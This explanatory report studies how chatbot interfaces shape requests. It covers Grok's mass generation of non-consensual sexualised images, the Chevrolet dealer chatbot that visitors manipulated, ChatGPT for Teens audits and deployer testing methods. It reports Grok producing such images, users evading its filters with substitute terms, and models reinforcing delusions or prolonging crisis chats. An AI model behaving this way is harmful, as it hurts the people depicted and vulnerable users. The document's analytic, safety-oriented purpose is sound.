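In August 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, launched an image and video tool called Grok Imagine. Users could turn a still picture into a short video by choosing a preset, one of which was called "Spicy". Jess Weatherbed, a reporter at The Verge, generated a picture of Taylor Swift at a music festival, chose "Spicy" and got a video of the singer topless without asking for nudity.

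The preset, a mode button with a suggestive name, signalled that sexual material was available and supplied the sexual part of the request, so users didn't have to type it. One reporter's test can't establish how many people chose the preset, or how many of them would otherwise have typed something similar.

A much larger episode began on the social network X, where Grok has a public account that replies to users. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a British nonprofit, calls it "one-click" editing. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that users could alter photographs with simple requests such as "put her in a bikini". On 31 December, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

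Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used AI models to check 525,000 of the images and estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

Other counts were higher, partly because they included more kinds of image. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images (65%) as sexualised and extrapolated a total of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.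 The Center's definition included men and children, and anyone in underwear or swimwear. It would presumably also have covered the picture of himself that Musk willingly shared.

The sample is large enough that the sampling error in the 65% figure is less than one percentage point, so the definition matters far more. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

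Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied what happened after X restricted the feature. They collected about two million public Grok conversations from February and March 2026 and analysed the roughly 50,000 in which Grok made an image. About 3% of those produced a sexualised image of a real person without their consent.

| Date | Change or count |
|---|---|
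| August 2025 | xAI launches Grok Imagine with a "Spicy" preset |
| 29 December 2025 | X introduces the photo-editing feature |
| 31 December | Musk shares his bikini picture, and the number of images soars |
| 2 January 2026 | Requests peak at 199,612 in a day |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its figure of 53% |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits image creation through Grok's account to paying users |
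| 14 January | X adds limits on sexualised edits of real people |
| 22 January | Conger and colleagues publish their estimate of 1.8 million images, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate its estimate of three million |
| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues find non-consensual sexual images in about 3% of image conversations |

Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition, which required a real person and a request for sexualised content, and they counted conversations instead of individual images. The fall from 65% to 3% therefore does not measure how well the restrictions worked.

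Several product features could have contributed to the surge. The label "Spicy" probably explains little of it, because people on X were typing requests to Grok's account or using the editing feature, not choosing that preset. The label may have given Grok a reputation for sexual content months earlier, but none of the counts measure that effect.

Ease of use is a more plausible explanation. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that people previously had to take to make and share such an image: find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private and post it somewhere else. On X, the tool and often the photograph were already there, and Grok posted the result, so a user could do all of this with one short reply. In Davis and Chouinard's terms, the product went from allowing these images to encouraging them.

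People could also see and copy one another's requests. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts, and The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Users coached one another on what to write. The public requests were probably what Don Norman calls an accidental signifier, an unintended cue that shows people what they can do.

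The effects of ease of use and imitation can be roughly separated by date. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total was about 4.6 million images from 29 December, and Conger and colleagues' was about 4.4 million from 31 December. The difference suggests about 100,000 images a day on the first two days of the editing feature, compared with about 16,000 a day in the week before and 490,000 a day after Musk's post. If so, both the feature and the publicity had large effects. But this calculation depends on a small difference between two rounded totals that may have come from different data, and Musk's post may have coincided with growth that had already begun.

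Weak refusals also mattered, because Grok could have declined every one of these requests. Conger and colleagues report that after the January limits, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images with leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Lefkowitz of 43 incidents, in which users got around the safeguards with substitute terms. In Fontana and colleagues' own data, the most common request was to make clothing more revealing (60% of the abusive conversations), while 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity. A filter that detects only requests to undress someone would miss many of these requests.

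Even the later data don't show how often users made harmful requests, because Fontana and colleagues analysed only conversations that ended with an image, which excludes requests that Grok refused outright. They found roughly 1,500 abusive conversations, about 0.07% of the two million they collected. This share approximates the rate of one kind of misuse on Grok's public account, but a drop in it could reflect fewer requests or more refusals.

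X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI answered Conger and colleagues' request for comment. Conger and colleagues report that limiting Grok's account to paying users significantly reduced the number of images. But requests had already peaked about six days earlier, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, so part of the drop may have come from people losing interest. Some users may also have moved to Grok's own app and website, which the restrictions did not cover.

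Demand for these images existed before the editing feature. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, and quotes a post in which someone asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Some people who used Grok would therefore have used another tool if the feature had never launched. Most probably would not have, given how much effort the older tools took, but the counts don't show whether this is right.

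### The Chevrolet dealer's chatbot

The label on a car dealer's chatbot in 2023 is a simpler case, and much closer to an ordinary entry screen. Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville in California when he saw a chat window labeled "powered by ChatGPT". He told Business Insider that the label made him want to see how general the chatbot was, so he asked for something as far from Chevrolet as he could think of, and the chatbot wrote him a Python script.

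By White's own account, the three-word label prompted his off-topic request. He learned from it that a chat window for questions about cars could also write software, which the rest of the page didn't show. He made this connection because he already knew what ChatGPT was, and a shopper who didn't would have learned much less from the label.

Other people's requests to the chatbot spread mainly through screenshots. White's post on Mastodon, a social network, got thousands of likes and reposts, and a copy went viral on X within hours. Another user on Threads presented the chatbot as a way to save $20 a month on a ChatGPT subscription, according to The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support*. One visitor got the chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, though the offer was not legally binding.

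Most of these visitors had presumably heard about the trick before they opened the dealer's website, so the label on the page did not give them the idea. The label may still have helped the story spread, because the screenshots showed the words "Powered by ChatGPT", as The Autopian reports. The posts also changed who was using the chatbot. Fullpath, which made it, first noticed the problem through an automatic alert about unusual traffic.

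Fullpath shut down the chatbot on that dealer's site. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that the pranksters behaved nothing like normal shoppers, who ask about brake lights or book a service. He also said that failed attempts far outnumbered successful ones and that some people had kept trying for hours. Business Insider reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused, but neither he nor Business Insider published a count. Anyone judging by the screenshots would have overestimated how easily the chatbot could be manipulated, because people have little reason to share refusals.

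Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers were using Fullpath's chatbots, which had been on sale for about six months. If many of these chatbots carried the same label, it had been visible for months without causing a similar rush, and the viral posts were the more important cause. Comparing off-topic requests at dealers with and without the label, before White's post, would have helped show the label's effect.

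The incident is also weak evidence about misuse, because the request for a Python script was harmless and most of the other requests were jokes. The label led at least one curious person to test the chatbot's limits, but the case gives no reason to think the label would attract requests for help with stalking.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which is a set of features rather than a separate model. The features are turned on for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Several are part of the entry screen, including conversation starters about learning and five introductory pop-ups, one of which explains that ChatGPT takes extra care with sensitive topics. Others, such as reminders to take a break, appear during a conversation.

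Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for sensible use of digital media, was already testing ChatGPT that summer and repeated its tests after the launch. In October 2026 it published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which describes more than 4,000 test prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. The report rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, although the chatbot generally did not give instructions for self-harm and consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay.

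Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that good replies to 201 of the mental health prompts should mention a source of help. The institute compared the replies to these prompts before and after the launch.

| Share of replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ended with a question | 28% | 2% |
| Contained any question | Nearly all | 13% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
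| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Questions nearly disappeared from the replies, and many of those lost were safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint or had taken any laxatives. The new assessment objects to losing these checks. In November 2025, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* had criticised chatbots for ending replies with follow-up questions that encouraged more conversation instead of sending teenagers to a person who could help. The two criticisms are compatible, because a chatbot can ask about an overdose without asking questions that prolong the chat.

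Some replies still invited users to continue, but with statements instead of questions, so a deployer that counted only question marks would wrongly conclude that it had almost eliminated follow-up suggestions. After a tester described coincidences that seemed to carry personal messages, a possible sign of psychosis, ChatGPT ended its reply with "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." Other crisis replies ended with offers beginning "If you want, I can help you…". The institute calls such cues pervasive but gives no percentage, so it's unclear whether they became more or less common after the launch.

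The interface also interrupted these conversations with requests for feedback, which is a mistake however often it happens. Deep into a conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT asked the tester which of two replies they preferred. An hour into one about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating.

The tests of Study mode, which is meant to guide students through a problem, are more relevant to how buttons shape requests. ChatGPT for Teens often responded to homework with a pop-up that included the option "Show me the answer". With Study mode off, a reminder about it appeared in 91% of test runs, but ChatGPT then completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them. The testers were trying to get the work done, so we can't infer from this result how many real students would have followed the reminder.

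OpenAI disputed several of the findings. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports these objections:

- Much of the testing of parental alerts took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours.
- The system that predicts a user's age can take up to two weeks, so some accounts would not yet have switched to the teen version.
- OpenAI's own, larger dataset shows that under-18s saw more hotline resources during the period, not fewer.
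- Students can leave Study mode during hours set by a parent because OpenAI designed it that way, after consulting education experts and teenagers.

The objection about linking matters most for the claim that more than a dozen new accounts produced no parental alerts during explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent. The institute found that some had been linked for less time and others for more, and it stood by its interpretation. The claim therefore rests only on the accounts linked for long enough, which are part of an already small group. OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), that the timing made the findings inaccurate. But the linking delay has no obvious bearing on whether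 a reply ended with a question.

The institute's and OpenAI's hotline figures can both be correct. The institute measured the share of replies to a fixed set of prompts, while OpenAI described an increase in the resources that under-18s saw. OpenAI's number could rise because ChatGPT offered help more readily or because more teenagers talked about a crisis.

The timing of the tests makes it hard to tell whether the new design caused the changes. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, which could explain the shorter replies and missing questions. The drop from 77% to 74% is also only about six of the 201 prompts and could easily be chance. ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though the institute says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk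 Assessment* that it keeps full editorial independence.

The assessment did not measure whether the new starters or the introductory pop-ups changed what teenagers asked. Testers sent the same prompts before and after the launch. This was the right way to compare replies, but it couldn't show whether a starter about algebra led teenagers to ask more about algebra, or whether a pop-up about wellbeing led them to mention a bad night.

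### The same model in a chat window and through an API

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether a model's replies depend on how a tester reaches it. Researchers often use an API, which lets a program send messages to the model, because copying messages into a website by hand is slow. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API version of ChatGPT-5 used in this audit points to the version currently in ChatGPT, so testers might expect similar replies from both.

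The audit used 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, signs of mania and similar subjects. In one, the writer asked whether it would be cheating to schedule tasks for the few minutes when they were "the axis" and clocks lined up. A language model, Kimi K2, played the user and continued each conversation for 20 turns. The researchers tested each opening message on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the chat window and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations.

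Two research assistants then graded each reply. They gave each instance of harmful behaviour (such as reinforcing a delusion) or protective behaviour (such as suggesting professional help) one to three points, depending on its strength. The table shows the average points per turn.

| Model and route | Harmful behaviours | Protective behaviours | Referrals to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, chat window | 7.40 | 2.39 | 0.81 |
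| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| ChatGPT-5, chat window | 2.26 | 3.22 | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 | 1.50 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the real product, and almost never referred the user to help there. ChatGPT-5 seemed slightly better through the API, but with only 14 conversations in each group, its differences could be due to chance. Testers therefore can't correct API results by assuming that the real product is always safer.

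The chat window's greeting or placeholder text probably didn't cause these differences, because Kimi K2 never received that text. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the product may use different hidden instructions, safety filters or training, or may pass sensitive conversations to another model.

Deployers can change any of these things without telling anyone. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 through the API with results from that August. The August version showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour, while the October version showed far more protective than harmful behaviour. The scores in the table describe two old models, but an unannounced change this large could hide the effect of a new entry screen in any before-and-after test.

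The simulated user is another weakness. Kirgis and colleagues had Kimi K2 play the user, instructed it to be trusting and willing to be led, and did not compare its messages with real conversations. In one test, it wrote that it was in an ambulance, then at the hospital, and kept chatting throughout.

More importantly for entry screens, the researchers chose every opening message, so the audit doesn't show how many people would open a conversation this way or whether a different screen would change that number. It does provide good evidence that the interface and model need to be tested together.

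### How often people take a path to harm

A single well-documented audit or incident is enough to prove that a chatbot's design can lead to harm, and may justify fixing it. In one case, someone got a sexualised picture of a stranger by replying to a post. In another, a chatbot invited a tester who was simulating a crisis to keep talking.

To estimate how often people take the path, we need to know how often they make the relevant request. Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot fails to offer help in 26% of crisis conversations. If one in 10,000 real conversations is about such a crisis, a million conversations contain 26 failures. If one in 100 is, a million conversations contain 2,600. The audit would report 26% in both cases, because the testers decided how many crisis prompts to send. In the formula N × h × a, audits of harmful requests mainly measure a.

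Incidents tend to come to light because many people made a request or because one result was striking, so uneventful periods go unreported. Grok is a partial exception because researchers could count its public images. However, Fontana and colleagues had to sample recent replies through ten accounts created for the purpose, and they could not see private use of the app. Marsh says that X blocked outside research into the wider problem.

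Even a complete count would not show how much of the harm the design caused, because none of these four cases had a randomised comparison like those for the warnings on Twitter and the decoy website. The launch of ChatGPT for Teens may have come close to one. OpenAI turned the features on gradually, so for a time only some teenagers had the new starters. If the order was random, OpenAI could compare the two groups' first messages to find out whether the starters changed what they asked.

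## How deployers can test and choose an entry screen

A deployer with many users can randomly assign them different entry screens and compare what they ask, a test that the published research lacks. This is fairly simple for ordinary requests. But harmful requests are so rare that the test must be very large, and small errors in counting them can reverse the result.

### Running a live test

Before starting a test, the deployer should write down which outcomes it will compare, how many users it needs and when the test will end. Otherwise it may stop as soon as the results look good, or report only the topics that happened to change.

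Each user should get one screen at random and keep it on every visit. If the deployer randomised visits instead, the same person would see several screens, and a starter they saw on one visit could influence what they typed on the next. Random assignment can isolate the screen's effect, as *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) explains. All groups still need the same model, hidden instructions and filters.

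One group should see a plain screen, with an empty text box and only the legally required notices. The published tests by ByteDance and Baidu had no such group. To test starters and a rule notice together, a deployer can use four versions: plain, starters only, notice only, and both. It can then compare all the users who saw starters with all those who didn't, and do the same for the notice. Finding out whether the notice works differently alongside starters would take a much larger test.

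For each request, the deployer should record which starters were on the screen, in what order, and whether the user clicked one, edited one, pressed a mode button, accepted a follow-up suggestion or typed the request from scratch. It can then analyse typed requests separately. Suppose 1,000 users of the plain screen type 40 requests about recipes, while 1,000 users with a recipe starter click it 25 times and type 30. The total rises from 40 to 55, so only 15 of the 25 clicks were extra requests, and the other 10 replaced requests that users would have typed. If typed requests had risen to 50 instead, the starter would also have led users to type more recipe requests.

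The analysis should include everyone the deployer assigned to a screen, even people who left without typing. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) distinguishes count metrics, such as harmful requests per user, from ratio metrics, such as harmful requests divided by all requests. A deployer needs both, because extra harmless requests lower the ratio even if the number of harmful requests stays the same. The deployer should also report the share of users who make at least one harmful request, since one person who makes many barely changes that share.

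The test should continue beyond the first session, perhaps for four weeks, with separate results for new users. Starters may stop affecting what people ask once they know the product, or people may keep making a kind of request they first discovered through a starter. Deployers should count anyone who has stopped using the chatbot by the third week as having sent zero requests that week. Comparing only the people who came back would be misleading if the screens retained different kinds of users.

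### How many requests the test needs

Suppose 0.20% of requests are harmful with the old screen, and the deployer wants to detect a fall to 0.16%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no change. The number of independent requests needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

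Here p₁ is 0.0020 and p₂ is 0.0016. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The result is about 176,000 requests per group, or 352,000 in total. Larger changes are easier to detect, so a fall by half, to 0.10%, would take only about 23,500 requests per group.

A change in misuse is even harder to detect. If the system helps with one harmful request in ten, the same improvement lowers the misuse rate from 0.020% to 0.016%, and the test needs about 1.8 million requests per group.

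These figures hold only if requests are independent, but one person's requests tend to be alike. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that ignoring this makes the results look more precise than they are. To plan for it, a deployer can multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per user and ρ measures how similar one user's requests are, from 0 (no more alike than requests from different users) to 1 (identical). With ten requests per user, the test needs about 255,000 requests per group if ρ is 0.05 and about 650,000 if ρ is 0.3. It needs even more if some users send far more requests than others.

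After the test, the deployer can calculate the uncertainty from each user's totals. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) describes a standard way to do this when a test randomises users but measures something smaller, such as page views or requests. For the harmful-request rate h, the method gives approximately

standard error of h = √[sum over users of (Sᵢ − h × Nᵢ)²] ÷ total requests

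where Sᵢ is the number of harmful requests from user i and Nᵢ is the number of all their requests. Imagine 10,000 users who send ten requests each, with 200 harmful requests among them. If 200 people sent one harmful request each, the standard error is equivalent to about 14 requests. If 20 people sent ten each, it is about 45. A difference of 40 harmful requests between two screens would be much less convincing in the second case, because a few persistent people could have landed in one group by chance.

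A laboratory study with a few hundred people is too small to show whether a notice reduces harmful requests. If 150 participants per group made ten requests each, about three of each group's 1,500 requests would be harmful at a rate of 0.20%. Even if a notice prevented all three, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers could get more harmful requests by telling participants to misbehave, but the result would no longer show how many people choose to. Small studies are still useful for checking whether people notice and understand a rule. Many deployers are also too small for the full test, since the two GOV.UK Chat pilots together produced less than a tenth of the 352,000 requests it needs.

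### When most flagged requests are harmless

Nobody can read that many requests, so the deployer will need a classifier. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful requests (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.5% of harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). If 2,000 of a million requests are harmful, it flags 1,800 harmful requests and 4,990 harmless ones (0.5% of 998,000). Only about 27% of the 6,790 flagged requests are harmful.

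Those false alarms can hide a real difference between screens or produce a false one. The table shows invented results per million requests. In the last two rows, the new screen includes a starter about crime novels, and specificity falls slightly because the classifier mistakes some of the resulting fiction for real requests.

| Screen | Harmful requests | Specificity | Flagged requests | Apparent change |
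|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 2,000 | 99.5% | 6,790 | |
| New screen prevents a fifth of harmful requests | 1,600 | 99.5% | 6,432 | −5% |
| New screen prevents none but adds fiction | 2,000 | 99.4% | 7,788 | +15% |
| New screen prevents a fifth and adds fiction | 1,600 | 99.4% | 7,430 | +9% |

In the second row, a 20% improvement looks like 5%, and detecting it from the flags would take about 800,000 independent requests per group. In the last row, a screen that reduced harmful requests appears to have increased them.

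If the deployer knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the count:

estimated harmful-request rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old screen, this gives (0.00679 − 0.005) ÷ 0.895, which is the correct 0.20%. But if the deployer applied the old screen's specificity to the third row, it would get 0.31% instead of 0.20%, so it has to measure the error rates separately for each screen.

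To do that, people should label a random sample of requests from every group without knowing which screen the user saw. The sample must include requests that the classifier didn't flag, although only about one in 5,000 of those is harmful in this example. Reviewers can save effort by sampling more heavily from requests with higher risk scores and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) shows how such errors distort comparisons, using a popular toxicity classifier, and tests four statistical corrections.

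Large platforms can also use classifier scores to estimate how much content breaks the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes using a labelled random sample to estimate how likely content with each score is to break the rules, then applying those probabilities to the platform's much larger logs. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the platform's tests could typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. Few chatbot deployers will label that many requests, and those that do would still need to check that a given score corresponds to the same probability on both screens.

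Reviewers also have to judge whether the system helped with each harmful request. If a model does the judging, it should preferably not be the model that wrote the reply. For this reason, the browser extension built by Elangovan and colleagues picks a checking model from a different provider by default.

### Choosing what to put on the screen

Most deployers will have to choose a screen before they have results of their own. In the table below, "strong" means several randomised experiments found effects in the same direction, "moderate" means some good evidence exists but mostly from a different setting, and "weak" means the support is indirect or conflicting.

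| Choice | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the chatbot's scope | Moderate for ordinary requests, none for misuse | Some people with a suitable but unlisted question will leave |
| Choose starters that match tested abilities | Moderate that people use starters, weak that testing them first improves results | Staff must test again whenever the model changes |
| Don't rank starters by clicks alone | Moderate, from live products | Decisions take longer and need human ratings |
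| Offer emotional topics only with adequate support | Weak on how many people a starter would bring in, moderate that poor replies are a real risk | Someone who would have told nobody gets no invitation |
| Post short rules | Moderate on a forum, weak for chatbots | Some people who need help may say nothing |
| Keep refusals and crisis responses on every screen | Strong that warnings alone leave many people undeterred | The system will refuse some harmless requests |

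A narrow service should state its scope in a few words, such as "Ask about orders, returns and repairs". Survey respondents mostly stayed within the options they heard, and chatbot users may do the same. Staying within the listed options helps a shop but could hurt a general assistant, because its designers can't list everything people might want. A visible way to reach a person would help customers with unusual problems.

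Before adding a starter, staff should test it with the live model and safeguards, along with the messages users might send next. A few successful runs aren't enough, because even 300 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, which would mean 1,000 bad answers if users clicked the starter 100,000 times. That rate may be acceptable for a starter about recipes but not for one about medication.

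Deployers should judge starters by how many extra requests each one brings compared with the plain screen, and by whether the replies are good. They should shuffle the order of the starters so that none benefits from always being first. Clicks are plentiful and arrive quickly, but starters can attract them without bringing in many extra conversations, as IceBreaker's did.

A starter about feelings needs more preparation. Clinicians should help test long conversations, including ones that begin with an ordinary complaint and turn into a crisis. Crisis referrals must work in the user's country, and someone has to review the failures. The deployer can then start by offering the starter to a small share of adults. The chatbot needs to reply well even without the starter, because people will bring up their feelings anyway.

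Rules should be short and prohibit specific uses rather than whole subjects. "Do not discuss suicide" could silence the person who most needs a reply. "You can talk about suicidal thoughts here, but this assistant won't give instructions for self-harm" is longer but much safer. Suppose a badly worded notice prevents 100 harmful requests and also deters 20 people in distress from asking for support. If the system would have helped with only ten of the harmful requests, the notice prevented ten cases of misuse and left 20 people without support. The deployer would probably still call it a success, because its logs would show 100 fewer harmful requests. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, advises lawmakers not to rely on warning labels to teach users about harms, which is sensible advice for deployers too.

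Whatever the screen looks like, the model should still refuse dangerous requests and respond properly to a crisis, because many people carry on after a warning, as they did on Twitter. But if the classifier in the earlier example blocked every request it flagged, it would refuse 4,990 harmless requests to stop 1,800 harmful ones, so a second check before refusing would be worthwhile. An unnecessary helpline link does much less harm than an unnecessary refusal, so a deployer can offer help on weaker evidence than it would need to block a request.

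### Notices that the law requires

Several laws require notices, mostly so users know they aren't talking to a person. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service or some other narrow purposes. Eichen and Leong think this definition is likely to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as those sold as companions (*Adam's Law*, 2026).

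New York's rule is in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), and Hawaii's is in the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European Union's rule is the European Commission's *Article 50*, part of the AI Act. These are the main notice requirements in force in early December 2026:

| Law | In force | What users must be told |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | That the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Known minors must always be told it is AI and, by default, get a reminder of this and to take a break at least every three hours |
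| New York | Yes | That they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues |
| Hawaii, Act 248 | Since 14 July 2026 | That the companion is AI, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Known minors must get either a permanent visible disclaimer, or a notice at the start of each session and at least hourly, with a reminder to take a break |
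| European Union, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026 | That they are interacting with AI, by the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious |

A deployer can comply with all four of these laws without posting a notice that lists what users may not ask for.

The European duty falls on the "provider" of the system. In the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers include organisations that have a system developed and put it into service under their own name. A company that commissions a chatbot and offers it under its own brand may therefore be a provider, even if another company built the underlying model. The Commission also says the exception for obvious cases should be read narrowly.

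Similar laws take effect in nine more American states in 2027, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All 12 states require some disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and a protocol for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to help. The referral comes after the user has written something, so a helpline number on the entry screen would not replace it.

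California's SB 1119, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), will delete SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. Eichen and Leong report that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but that the section with the replacement notice does not apply until 1 July. Read literally, California's companion chatbot law will have no special reminder for minors during those six months, though the general AI notice and the warning about suitability will remain.

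From July 2027, SB 1119 requires operators that allow children to use a companion chatbot to tell them, in suitable language, that it is AI and to repeat the notice periodically during long interactions, though the bill sets no exact interval. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, these operators must also test the interface with representative groups of children and parents to make sure they can find and use the safety features.

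New York went further in October 2026, when it enacted a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets operators offer certain features only to users they have determined are not minors. One of these features is generating unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. A chatbot that greets a teenager with "How are you feeling tonight?" could break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a starter such as "Talk through your day", which the deployer writes in advance and the user chooses to click.
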